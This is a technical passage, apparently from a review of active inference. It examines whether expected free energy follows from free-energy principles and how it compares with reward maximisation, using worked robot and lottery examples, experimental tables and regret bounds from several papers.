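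One update with Pearl's rule increases the expected value of C, and one with Jeffrey's rule reduces the divergence between C and the outcomes that the updated model predicts. Tull and colleagues say that the rules maximise and minimise these quantities, which is too strong. In the example, Pearl's rule raises the expected value of C from 0.58 to 0.59, whereas always following the 90% policy would raise it to 0.66.

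The right rule depends on what the designer meant by 0.7. If it means that warm is better than cold, Pearl's rule is appropriate because it always favors more warmth. If it means that the reading should be warm 70% of the time, Jeffrey's rule fits better. Tull and colleagues suggest that Pearl's rule may be natural for planning if preferences are values attached to outcomes, and that Jeffrey's may suit perception better. They leave planning by Jeffrey's rule to later work.

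### From the exact plan to the free-energy formula

Tull and colleagues (Theorem 39) derive the free-energy formula in two steps, replacing the two factors that are hard to compute.

In the perception step, the agent finds, for each policy, the belief about present states with the lowest variational free energy F(π). It then replaces P(o|π) with e^(−F(π)). For a definite observation, this replacement is exact if the agent finds the true minimum, because the lowest possible F is −ln P(o|π). The robot's F is 0.92, and e^(−0.92) is about 0.4, which matches its P(o|π).

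In the prediction step, the agent uses this belief to predict future states and observations, computes G(π), and replaces the average preference with e^(−G(π)). Multiplying the three factors and normalising gives softmax(ln E − F − G).

This derivation is cleaner than most because it uses only the model's structure and Pearl's rule, and it shows why habit, evidence and preference multiply. But when the observation is definite and the agent's inference is good, all the error comes from replacing the average preference with e^(−G(π)).

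### How good the approximation is

Proposition 37 is the result that is supposed to license this replacement. In the August 2023 version of the paper by Tull and colleagues, which the University of Bamberg still listed as a preprint in December 2025, the proposition states that e^(−G) is approximately equal to the average preference and never above it. The proof goes through a third quantity, the expected surprise of the preferences:

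S(π) = −Σ_o Q(o|π) ln C(o)

This is the pragmatic value with its sign reversed. The proof relies on two inequalities:

- G ≤ S, because G is S minus the expected information gain, which is never negative. It follows that e^(−G) ≥ e^(−S).
- e^(−S) ≤ the average preference. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds because a geometric average is never larger than an ordinary one.

Both inequalities put e^(−S) at the bottom. Neither says whether e^(−G) is above or below the average preference, so the claimed bound does not follow. It is also false in the example with the soft preference:

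| | 90% policy | 50% policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Expected surprise, S | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Information gain | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| G | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| e^(−S) | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| e^(−G) | 0.89 | 0.92 |

For the 90% policy, e^(−G) is 0.89, while the average preference is 0.66. The gap is larger for the 50% policy, so the expected free energy reverses the exact ranking.

The table also shows that the error comes from the information gain. Replacing the average preference with e^(−S) changes little, and a plan based on S alone would give the 90% policy a probability of 0.58, close to the exact 0.57. The 50% policy has the less predictable outcome, so the robot expects to learn more from seeing it, and this counts in the policy's favour when G is calculated. If both policies had the same information gain, it would cancel when the robot normalised the probabilities.

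With the hard preference, the information gain is the same as before, but the other step fails. The logarithm of 0.01 is so large in magnitude that the 50% policy's risk of a cold reading dominates its score. The expected free energy therefore gives the 90% policy a probability of 0.81, while exact updating gives it 0.64. As the goal becomes harder, the three update rules all approach the ordinary Bayesian answer of 0.643, but the expected free energy pushes the probability of the 90% policy towards 1. If C assigns cold a probability of exactly zero, exact updating still gives an answer, but the free-energy formula does not, because the risks are infinite.

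The original robot avoided these problems because its sensor is noisy and its two policies offer nearly the same information gain. Its e^(−G) values are close to its average preferences, though the value for switching, 0.696, is still slightly above the supposed limit of 0.695.

An agent can still plan with softmax(ln E − F − G) however it is derived, but the derivation gives only an approximation. Tull and colleagues say that more work could set bounds on how well their approximations hold. Without such bounds, the derivation does not guarantee that the free-energy plan ranks policies in the same order as the exact plan. A designer with a small model can compute both plans and compare them.

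### Is it the free energy of the future?

The more common justification starts from the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, which holds that living systems act to minimise the surprise of their sensations. By this argument, an agent that minimises free energy must have some prior belief about which policies it will follow. If it believed it would follow policies that raise its free energy, it would not be a free-energy-minimising agent, so its prior must favour policies that minimise future free energy. Because it has not yet seen the future, it has to use an expected value. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still presents planning this way, as the result of placing priors over paths so as to minimise expected free energy.

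Millidge and colleagues accept the outline of this argument but deny that it leads to the expected free energy. It requires a definition of the free energy of a future that has not happened, and there is more than one candidate. They propose the free energy of the future (FEF), which keeps the form of variational free energy and averages over predicted observations:

FEF(π) = E_Q(o,s|π)[ln Q(s|o) − ln T(o, s)]

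G(π) = E_Q(o,s|π)[ln Q(s|π) − ln T(o, s)]

T is a joint distribution biased towards the agent's preferences, which they build for G by combining C(o) with the agent's own posterior over states. The only difference between the two formulas is the belief in the first term. Variational free energy uses what the agent believes after an observation, and so does the FEF. The expected free energy uses what the agent believes beforehand. Subtracting one from the other gives

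G(π) = FEF(π) − expected information gain

On this analysis, the epistemic value appears in G because the definition subtracts it, not because it emerges from extending free energy into the future. This matters because advocates often say that active inference derives curiosity, while other approaches have to add it by hand.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the FEF discourages exploration, since one way of splitting it includes the information gain as a term to be minimised. Whether it does depends on how the preferences enter T. With preferences over observations and exact inference, an appendix to the same paper reduces the FEF to the expected surprise S. The information gain drops out, so an agent that minimises the FEF is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. In the two-policy example, the FEF would be 0.44 and 0.78, which ranks the policies in the same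 order as Pearl's rule.

They also object to using the expected free energy, G, as a bound on surprise, S. Once inference is accurate, G is a lower bound, which they call "the wrong way around", so lowering G can leave S higher than before. The 50% policy, for example, has the lower G but the higher S. The same inequality, G ≤ S, causes the problem in Proposition 37. G becomes an upper bound only if the error in the agent's inference is larger than the information gain, which is most likely when the agent has just begun fitting its beliefs.

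Several attempts to repair the derivation fail for related reasons. One obtains the right expression but averages it over states and observations as if they were independent, in which case the agent could learn nothing about states from observations. Another assumes that an observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, which produces the expected free energy but makes the information gain zero. Millidge and colleagues find the same assumption in a proof from Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis.

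Their own replacement is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it would like to happen:

FEEF(π) = KL[Q(o, s|π) ‖ T(o, s)]

The FEEF has an obvious meaning and keeps the epistemic term. It also reduces to variational free energy once the agent has the observation, so a single objective could cover both perception and planning. Unlike G, it leaves out the ambiguity term. With preferences over observations and exact inference, only the risk over observations remains. This makes little difference for the original robot, giving 66% to staying instead of 61%. In the two-policy example ambiguity is zero, so the FEEF equals G and reverses the exact ranking in the same way.

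The expected free energy can also be defended without deriving it from variational free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes it as Bayes-optimal both in the sense of decision theory, which concerns getting preferred outcomes, and in the sense of experimental design, which concerns choosing the most informative observations. The expected free energy does contain both criteria, but the optimality of each for its own purpose does not show that their sum is optimal for an agent with both purposes, or that one unit of information is worth one unit of log preference. Millidge and colleagues accept a more modest argument, that exploring makes an agent do worse in the short run but usually better later. They do not object to using the expected free energy on those grounds, although the same argument supports any other exploration bonus.

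### Building expected free energy from extra priors

Nuijten and colleagues, in their paper on planning as variational inference, show that an agent can arrive at the expected free energy by minimising variational free energy after all, if its model contains some additional factors. They start with a predictive model p of future observations y, states x, actions u and unknown parameters θ. They multiply it by a preference distribution over states and then by three "epistemic priors":

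- a prior over plans, proportional to the exponential of H[q(x|u)], which favours plans that keep many future states open
- a prior over states, which favours states whose observations are predictable
- a prior over pairs of observations and states, which favours pairs that would teach the agent most about θ

Variational free energy contains minus the logarithm of every factor in the model. The prior over plans therefore contributes minus the entropy of the predicted states, and this combines with minus the log preference to give the risk. The prior over states contributes the ambiguity, and the third prior subtracts the novelty. Together they make up G, and the free energy becomes

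F[q] = E_q(u)[G(u)] + complexity + constant

Minimising this over plans gives softmax(ln p(u) − G(u) − B(u)), where p(u) serves as the habit prior and B(u) is the complexity of each plan. B(u) measures how far the agent's approximate predictions are from those of its model, and is zero if they agree. Nuijten and colleagues published a first version of the result in April 2025, with Bert de Vries as lead author. In that version, they interpret B(u) as a penalty for limited computing resources, for instance when an agent has only a few milliseconds to choose.

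The mathematics is sound, but it is weak as a justification. According to the 2026 version, the epistemic priors do not encode any intuitive prior preference and were constructed to produce this decomposition. A designer could obtain any other cost function J(u) in the same way, by adding a prior proportional to e^(−J(u)). The epistemic priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the posterior that the agent is trying to find, so the agent has to search for a q that minimises a free energy whose definition changes with q. In the reported experiments, standard gradient methods converged reliably on such a solution.

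The practical benefit is clearer. An agent that plans by ordinary variational inference can use the approximation methods that already exist for it. The 2025 version had no simulations, and the 2026 version adds tests in three environments:

- In the T-maze, a reward is in one of two arms, and a cue in the opposite direction shows which.
- In the Reactivity Maze, a cue again identifies the right goal, but the agent leaves the cue at a random location, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. It can also give up and settle for a safe location with a reward of 0.33, compared with 1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one.
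- In DoorKey, a standard grid task, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 area around it. It has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

One of the agents had the preference distribution but no epistemic priors. If q is unrestricted, minimizing this agent's free energy gives the exact plan by Pearl's rule, with preferences over states instead of observations. The experiments did restrict q, so this agent's plan only approximates the exact one. A second agent added the entropy correction against optimistic inference. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent reached the goal, from 200 episodes in each maze and 100 in DoorKey.

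| | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Preferences and entropy correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Preferences and epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | Not run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Not run |

The agents without epistemic priors never visited the cue in either maze. In the T-maze they were in effect guessing, and in the Reactivity Maze the agent that had only preferences took the safe option every time. Agreement with the exact plan is therefore not the only standard for judging G. The information gain that reversed the ranking of the two policies also leads an agent to look at a cue before it commits. Rewarding information gain did not help the robot in the two-policy example, because it had no later decision in which to use what it learned.

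In DoorKey, the epistemic priors did not change the success rate. The agent comes across the key and the door while moving around, and Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the entropy correction is enough for this kind of task.

The last two rows show that the way an agent searches for a plan can matter as much as the objective. Standard expected free energy planning scores complete action sequences fixed in advance. In the Reactivity Maze, no fixed sequence works well after the cue, because the right move depends on a location the agent does not yet know. Every plan that includes the cue therefore looks poor, and the agent visited it in only 66% of episodes. Sophisticated inference (Friston and colleagues, 2021) also uses expected free energy, but it accounts for how the agent will revise its beliefs and actions along the way. With this method, the agent visited the cue in every episode.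 The agent with epistemic priors gets a similar benefit by inferring a separate distribution over actions for each state it might reach. Neither method that uses expected free energy directly could run in DoorKey, because the available software, pymdp, has to list every possible state and observation.

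## Testing whether preferences are rewards in another notation

A designer who already has a reward function R can turn it into a preference distribution with one formula:

C(o) = exp(λR(o)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(λR(o)) over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to one. The preference precision λ controls how sharply the preferences follow the reward. At λ = 0 the agent has no preferences, and as λ grows, C concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward.

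Taking logarithms reverses the translation and gives ln C(o) = λR(o) − ln Z, which is the original reward multiplied by a positive scale and shifted by a constant. Neither change affects which of two equally long policies has the higher expected log preference. The constant can matter when episodes end at different times, because the log of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can never raise the total. Normalising preferences separately in each context also loses their relative scale, which becomes a problem when models are joined.

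So the pragmatic value of a policy is its expected reward in different units. But the expected free energy (EFE) also contains the epistemic value, and whether preferences are just rewards in another notation depends on how much difference the epistemic value makes.

### Nearly identical behaviour on a frozen lake

Replacing rewards with preferences sometimes changes very little. Sajid and colleagues compared three kinds of agents on their 3 × 3 frozen lake, where an episode ends when the agent reaches the Frisbee, falls into the hole or has made 15 moves. The active inference agent's preferences were built from the reward. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent drew 50 plausible versions of the environment from its beliefs, solved each one and averaged the results. The third agent used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state without a model. The researchers varied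 the rewards and gave each agent a score of 100 for every episode in which it reached the Frisbee.

| Reward for Frisbee / hole / other tiles | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / −100 / 0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 100 / 0 / −10 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| 100 / −100 / −10 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 0 / −100 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
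| 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

Whenever the Frisbee had a positive reward, the two agents with explicit beliefs behaved almost identically and needed about three moves. They also failed in the same way when the only reward was a penalty for the hole. Both knew that the hole was in one of two places and the Frisbee in the other, so they avoided both until time ran out. With no rewards at all, both kept exploring, while the Q-learning agent went round in circles.

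In a second experiment, Sajid and colleagues swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes. The active inference agent averaged 98.9, against 64.4 for Bayesian reinforcement learning and about 66 for the better of two Q-learning agents. But the active inference agent's model included a hidden variable for the current layout, so it could infer a swap from a single bad episode. The Bayesian agent had no such variable and had to unlearn what it had counted. The researchers acknowledge that it might have done as well with explicit beliefs about the layout. The experiment therefore compares two models of the lake and provides little evidence about preferences and rewards.

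They also warn that the close match depends on the environment, and suggest that a maze with a noisy attractor state might show a difference between the agents. On the lake, an agent that knows where the Frisbee is can predict the result of every move, so it has nothing left to learn. The two objectives differ when an outcome stays unpredictable no matter how well the agent knows its environment.

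### A lottery that beats its own best prize

In an invented example, an agent has preferences C = (0.7, 0.3) over two outcomes, one better and one worse, and chooses between two policies. One policy produces the better outcome for certain. The other is a lottery that produces the better outcome with probability 0.7 and the worse one with probability 0.3. The outcomes are states of the world, and the agent observes them perfectly.

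A third policy has the same odds, but the randomness comes from a noisy sensor. The policy leads to a single known state in which the sensor gives the better reading 70% of the time. The preferences here are over readings.

| | Better outcome for certain | Lottery over states | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.36 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Epistemic value | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| G | 0.36 | 0 | 0.61 |

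The EFE ranks the lottery over states first because its predicted outcomes match C exactly. Expected log preference ranks the certain outcome first, as any ordinary reward would. The two scores differ by the epistemic value, as they did for the robot's 50% policy. The agent expects to learn 0.61 nats by seeing which state the lottery produces (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). With the noisy sensor, the agent already knows the state and learns nothing from the reading, so the same odds give the worst score of the three.

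In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice in economics, an agent gives each outcome a number and values a lottery at the average of those numbers. The average can't exceed the largest number, so a lottery is never better than its best prize. Here the certain outcomes score 0.36 and 1.20 and the lottery scores 0, where lower is better, so the lottery ranks above both. No choice of utilities for the two outcomes can reproduce that ranking, however the designer transforms the reward. The EFE violates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's independence axiom, which implies that mixing a worse prize into a better one cannot improve it.

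The noisy sensor shows a second departure. It gives the agent the same distribution over readings as the lottery, so the two must have the same expected utility over readings, yet their G differs by 0.61. An EFE agent therefore doesn't maximise the expected utility of its outcomes.

### Making the preferences sharper

The designer can restore the certain outcome by raising λ. Let the reward of each outcome be the log of its original preference, so that λ = 1 gives back C = (0.7, 0.3). The difference in reward between the outcomes is then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Choosing the lottery gives up 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.25 units of expected reward and gains 0.61 nats, so the agent prefers the certain outcome once

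λ > 0.61 / 0.25 ≈ 2.4

At that point C gives the better outcome a probability of about 0.88, but the problem remains for some lotteries. To prefer the certain outcome to a lottery that yields it 99% of the time, the agent needs λ above 6.6. At any finite λ, a lottery that matches C exactly scores zero and beats the certain outcome. But if the agent chooses from a finite number of policies, some λ is always high enough to avoid the problem.

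*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* turns this observation into a set of theorems. The theorems assume that the agent knows the reward function and the transition probabilities and looks a finite number of steps ahead. As λ goes to infinity, every action sequence that minimises the EFE also maximises expected reward. When several sequences tie on reward, the agent takes the one with the most unpredictable future states, which the paper describes as keeping its options open.

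The result describes what happens as λ grows. It doesn't justify using the limiting distribution itself as C, because that distribution's zero probabilities would bring back the infinite risks of a completely hard goal.

Maximising over action sequences is also a weaker standard than the usual one for optimality in reinforcement learning. A policy is Bellman-optimal if it specifies the best action for every state the agent might reach, at every time. The paper shows that the standard active inference scheme is Bellman-optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general beyond that. The cause is the same weakness that limited the scheme in the Reactivity Maze, and raising λ doesn't fix it. Suppose the agent can make a safe first move that leads to a reward of 0.6, or a move that puts it in one of two rooms with equal probability. In one room, the left door leads to a reward of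 1 and the right door to nothing. In the other, the doors are swapped.

An agent that waits to see which room it is in before choosing a direction can always get a reward of 1. But a fixed sequence such as "enter, then go left" has an expected reward of only 0.5, so an agent that compares fixed sequences will, with a high λ, take the guaranteed 0.6 instead. Replanning after each move doesn't help, because the mistake is in the first move.

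The recursive scheme, sophisticated inference, avoids the mistake. It starts from the last decision and works backwards:

G(a_t | s_t) = KL[Q(s_{t+1} | a_t, s_t) ‖ C] + E[G(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1})]

The expectation assumes that the agent will choose its next action to minimise G in whichever state it reaches. In the limit of high λ, this is backward induction, so it is Bellman-optimal for any finite number of steps. The paper traces this classic method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess.

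The paper extends both results to agents that can't see the state directly, provided they infer it exactly. The published version of sophisticated inference generally infers it only approximately, so how much reward it collects in practice depends on how good its approximations are.

### Expected free energy as a reward on beliefs

These theorems say what happens when λ is very high. Wei asks how an EFE agent compares with a reward maximiser at ordinary values. His method is to write the EFE itself as a reward, one that depends on the agent's beliefs b about the state instead of on the state:

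R_EFE(b, a) = E[ln C(o′)] + IG(b, a)

IG is the expected information gain from the next observation o′. Reinforcement learning already has a theory of rewards and transitions defined on beliefs, so the two kinds of agents can be compared in the same terms. The Bayes-optimal agent, which maximizes expected reward given its beliefs, differs from the EFE agent in two ways.

A reward-maximizing agent has no information gain term in its objective. Its reward is linear in its beliefs, so the value of acting optimally is convex in them. More certain beliefs therefore have higher value on average, and the agent seeks information when that will help it earn reward later.

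Second, it plans with closed-loop beliefs, which means that it takes into account how each future observation will change its mind. The standard EFE agent plans with open-loop beliefs:

b′(s′) = Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This formula contains no observations, so the agent predicts its future beliefs as if it will receive no more sensory data, although it does receive data once it starts acting. Without the IG term, it would have no reason to consult a cue. Wei's main claim is that this epistemic value partly compensates for ignoring future observations, and so brings the agent closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

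As a side effect, the repair gives value to uncertainty itself, because uncertainty can be resolved. Wei proves that R_EFE is concave in the agent's beliefs. With a perfect sensor and two possible rooms, an agent that is certain of its room expects to learn nothing from the next reading, while one that gives each room a probability of 0.5 expects to learn 0.69 nats. The same concavity also favors the lottery, since the agent can learn about an unpredictable state. A steady supply of things to learn can distract such an agent from its task.

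Wei also considers the reward used in "active sensing", which is high when the agent's beliefs after the next observation are concentrated on few states. This reward is convex. The agent receives it for being certain rather than for becoming certain, so it may distract the agent less when there is also a task to do.

#### The regret bound

Wei's main theorem (Theorem 5.5) bounds the regret of both open-loop agents, which is the expected reward they lose compared with the Bayes-optimal agent:

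Regret without epistemic value ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (k + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²

Regret with epistemic value ≤ the same bound − (k + 1) I / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. I is the average information gain along the Bayes-optimal agent's path. The constant k limits how far the open-loop agents' behaviour can deviate from that path, and ε measures the remaining difference in how they rate its actions.

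The second bound is lower, but this supports the EFE less than it may appear to, because a lower upper bound on regret doesn't imply lower regret. The improvement is also small when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.95 and rewards no larger than 1, the information term shrinks by about 5%.

The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- Along the Bayes-optimal path, an observation must on average add at least as much pragmatic value as it takes away in epistemic value. In practice the designer has to make the differences in reward large enough.
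- The EFE agent's ratings of the optimal agent's actions must be no further off than those of the agent without epistemic value. Wei considers this reasonable because the EFE agent seeks information, but it assumes part of what one would like to prove.
- Every action the agents take must offer an information gain of at least 2 nats.

The last assumption is demanding. One reading can't provide more information than the log of the number of possible readings, and ln 7 is below 2, so the sensor needs at least eight possible readings. The heated-room robot has only two, so it can't meet the assumption. The agent must also keep learning at this rate for as long as it acts. Wei describes his assumptions as conservative and notes that in many environments the agent soon has little left to learn, after which all three agents behave much the same. The theorem is better read as explaining what the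 epistemic value is good for than as a guarantee for a particular agent.

#### Why the right λ depends on the planner

If C is proportional to exp(λR), dividing the whole reward by λ gives

R + IG/λ

so λ sets the exchange rate between reward and information. What a designer should do with it depends on how the agent plans. Sophisticated inference uses closed-loop beliefs, which already account for the usefulness of information. The IG term comes on top of that, and raising λ brings the agent closer to the Bayes-optimal one.

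Raising λ protects the standard agent from pointless lotteries, but it also makes the agent ignore useful cues. Information gain is the only term that makes up for the agent's open-loop planning, and a high enough λ lets expected reward outweigh it. Suppose a cue shows which of two arms holds a reward, and visiting the cue lowers expected reward by 0.1 units in the agent's open-loop calculation. The cue can provide at most 0.69 nats, so once λ is above 6.9, the agent will skip it, however much the information would have helped.

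### Comparison with control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own method for turning rewards into probabilities, called control as inference. The designer adds an imaginary observation, "the agent acted optimally", and makes its probability proportional to exp(λR). The agent then infers its actions as if it had received this observation. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) say that this method differs from active inference in where it puts the reward, which goes into the likelihood of the optimality observation instead of into a preference over outcomes.

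If the agent conditions on optimality exactly, this is the same as the exact plan by Pearl's rule. In the lottery example with λ = 1, the average preference is 0.70 for the certain outcome and 0.58 for the lottery, so the agent prefers the certain outcome. This method has a different weakness when a gamble's best outcome is better than the alternative's. Suppose the agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or flip a coin for 1 or 0, with an expected reward of 0.5. The table converts each method's score into units of reward, and the certain option is worth 0.60 in every case.

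| λ | Value of the coin flip, exact conditioning | Value of the coin flip, EFE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

Exact conditioning values a gamble at close to its expected reward when λ is low. When λ is high, it values the gamble at almost its best possible result, which is the optimistic inference that Nuijten and colleagues' entropy correction is meant to prevent. The EFE overvalues the coin flip when λ is low, because the outcome is unpredictable, and approaches its expected reward when λ is high. At λ = 3 both agents take the gamble, but for different reasons. With the same C, getting close to expected reward can therefore require a low λ in exact conditioning and a high λ in the EFE, which makes it harder to treat preferences and rewards as interchangeable.

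Practical versions of control as inference usually avoid the optimism. In the version that Kandemir and Çelikok analyse, the agent averages future values over its predicted states and applies exp(λR) only when choosing between actions, so it would value the coin flip at 0.5. It still lacks an information term. Its plan uses only the average of the possible transitions, so its uncertainty about them has no effect, and Kandemir and Çelikok cite earlier work showing that such agents fail to explore. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* instead says that control as inference loosely amounts to minimising risk without ambiguity. That description fits the variants that match a target distribution over states better than it fits the version above, which never rewards an unpredictable state.

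### Which theory contains the other

It is easy to argue that preferences and rewards differ only in notation. Sajid and colleagues write that in one sense the distinction is false, since a reward can be read as a log preference and a log preference as a reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* makes the same point about log priors and rewards. Shin and colleagues also show that the EFE obeys a recursion like the Bellman equation, with the EFE as a negative value function, so they could train their agents with standard Q-learning.

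However, the reward in their recursion depends on the agent's beliefs about hidden states, so the reward for the same event changes if the agent revises its model. Wei's version also needs a reward on beliefs. So the EFE can be written as a reward, but only if rewards can depend on beliefs as well as on the states and actions used in most reinforcement learning.

Those who think preferences differ substantively from rewards usually point to matching, where an agent spends time in states in proportion to their preferred probabilities. Sajid and colleagues say that an active inference agent does this, whereas a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state. They are right that an ordinary reward can't express a preference for such a split. The expected total of a reward on states depends only on how often the agent visits each one. If seven steps in one state and three in another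 give 7R₁ + 3R₂, then ten steps in whichever state has the higher reward give at least as much. The designer can get round this limit by adding memory to the state, such as a count of past visits, and rewarding the agent for reaching the right counts.

But the EFE doesn't express a preference for the split either. With C = (0.7, 0.3) at each of ten steps, compare three policies in a fully observed world:

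| Policy | Total risk over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Seven planned steps in the first state and three in the second | 6.11 |
| All ten steps in the first state | 3.57 |
| A fresh 70/30 draw at every step | 0 |

The planned schedule matches the preferred proportions exactly but scores worst. As with the soft goals on the grid, the agent is penalised for knowing where it will be at each step. The EFE is lowest when the agent is unpredictable to the right degree at each step, and it's hard to think of many goals a designer would describe that way. Writing the division into C is therefore the wrong way to make an agent divide its time between two places.

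Information seeking is a better candidate for a substantive difference, because it can improve behaviour. Sajid and colleagues stress that an agent with no preferences still explores in an orderly way, while a reward maximiser with no reward has nothing to do. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* adds that people also explore and keep their options open in ways that pure reward maximisation doesn't predict. Both points support including an information term, but they don't determine how much weight it should have.

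*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) supports Millidge and colleagues' objection that the EFE isn't just variational free energy extended into the future. Without the usual approximations, its derivation gives an expression that differs from the divergence between predicted and preferred states only by the entropy of the predicted observations. The entropy terms determine what attitude an agent should take toward lotteries, so if the theory doesn't settle which terms to include, it can't settle that attitude either.

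#### An economist's reply

Some advocates of active inference make the stronger claim that expected utility is a special case of their theory. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) disputes this using two versions of the T-maze from those advocates' own papers.

In the first version, the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, and the wrong arm gives a reward of -1. The original paper reports that an expected utility agent does badly because it is indifferent to the cue. Kuhn compares the two plans over both steps and finds that guessing has an expected value of 0, while checking the cue first leads to a certain reward of 1, so an expected utility maximiser should check. An agent that can only score fixed action sequences might well undervalue the cue, but that would be a fault of the planner, as in Wei's comparison, and not of expected utility.

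In the second version, the agent can correct a mistake. Guessing gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and checking the cue gives 1 for certain, so an agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between them. The original paper treats this indifference as a lack of caution, but Kuhn points out that economists usually model caution by applying a concave utility function, such as the square root, to the reward. The agent then prefers the certain 1.

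Kuhn adds an example in which active inference does worse by the same criterion. A paraglider can climb a mountain 1 km high with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high with a 40% chance. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 km and an outcome entropy of 0.67 nats, so an EFE agent with preferences built from height is indifferent between them. A risk-averse expected utility maximiser chooses the lower mountain.

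This example is less damaging than the lottery because the designer can repair it. If C is proportional to the exponential of a concave utility instead of the raw height, the EFE agent also prefers the lower mountain. Kuhn anticipates this reply and doubts that it fits active inference, which is meant to derive behaviour from physics and not from each agent's subjective utilities. That is a problem for active inference as a theory of behaviour, but a designer who only wants to specify a goal can still use the repair.

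Kuhn then tries to connect the two theories through bounded rationality, in which an agent maximises utility but is penalised for deliberating. He concludes that such an agent behaves exactly like an active inference agent when the states are fully observed. When they aren't, the two objectives differ by the ambiguity term, and the bounded agent minimises the free energy of the expected future instead.

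The first half of this conclusion is questionable because its derivation treats a normalising term as constant, although the term generally differs between actions. If we keep that term, the bounded agent values an action at (1/β) ln Σ_s P(s|a) exp(βU(s)), where U is the utility and a larger β means deliberation takes fewer resources. This is exact conditioning again. With β = 1 and utilities equal to log preferences, it gives −0.36 for the certain outcome and −0.54 for the lottery, so the bounded agent makes the opposite choice from the EFE agent. The equivalence holds only if we assume that the agent is matching a fixed distribution, which is the point in dispute.

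### When the agent has to learn its environment

Nearly everything so far assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state. Kandemir and Çelikok compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm, when both have to learn these transitions. Bayes-UCBVI encourages exploration by adding to each action's estimated value a margin large enough to cover the likely error in the estimate. In the version where both agents always take the action that looks best, they have the same beliefs about the transitions and differ only in what they add for exploration.

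The standard active inference agent draws its actions from a softmax. If the softmax's precision is fixed, the probability of every action stays above some minimum, so the agent never stops making mistakes and its total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The same is true of control as inference with a softmax.

Always taking the best-looking action doesn't solve the problem. After n tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks like 1/√n, while novelty, the information that another try would give about the transitions, shrinks like 1/n, so no fixed λ can keep the two in proportion. Leaving constants aside, 100 tries bring the error down to 0.1 and novelty to 0.01, and 10,000 tries bring them to 0.01 and 0.0001. An agent that has had bad luck with the best action can therefore stop choosing it for good before it has learned enough to correct its estimate.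 Kandemir and Çelikok construct a task with four states and two actions in which, with a probability of at least 1/24, the agent tries the best action only a limited number of times.

The other information term, the expected gain about states, doesn't disappear. When the agent can see the states, this term approaches the entropy of the true transitions, which stays positive unless the transitions are deterministic. On some tasks, the problem from the lottery example therefore recurs in every episode, and the agent's regret keeps growing at a constant rate even if it knows the true transitions and rewards.

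They fix this by dropping the information gain about states and replacing novelty with its square root, multiplied by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The weight of information relative to reward must rise as the agent gathers data, so the designer can't set it once as a constant. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) also uses an information weight that can change at each step. It shows that if some option always offers enough weighted information to offset its expected cost, the regret at each step is at most the weight times the information gained. Both papers choose the weight of information to obtain their guarantees, while the standard EFE leaves that choice to whoever sets λ.

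Even after this correction, active inference has no advantage while the reward stays the same. Kandemir and Çelikok's bound for it is somewhat worse than their bound for Bayes-UCBVI. It gains an advantage over Bayes-UCBVI when the goals depend on what the agent has seen, as when an agent sets its own targets. The margins in Bayes-UCBVI are reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but an adversary who looks at the agent's data can pick a goal for which they are wrong. The algorithm's regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Novelty doesn't depend on the goal, so the corrected active inference agent, started from a uniform prior, is protected against every goal at once. Some existing reinforcement learning methods have the same protection, because they bound the error in the transitions as a whole.

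In this setting, treating a goal as a preference measurably worsens performance. An active inference agent conditions on its preferences but doesn't learn from them, because its generative model has no variable for where they came from. Yet a goal can be evidence about the world. If someone who knows the building asks a robot to fetch a mug from the kitchen, there is probably a mug in the kitchen. Kandemir and Çelikok show that, in the hardest cases, changing goals multiply any agent's regret by about the fourth root of the number of states, compared with a fixed goal. For agents that ignore past goals, the multiplier is about the square root. With 10,000 states, the multipliers are 10 and 100 respectively, ignoring logarithmic factors.

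## Placing goals in a hierarchical model

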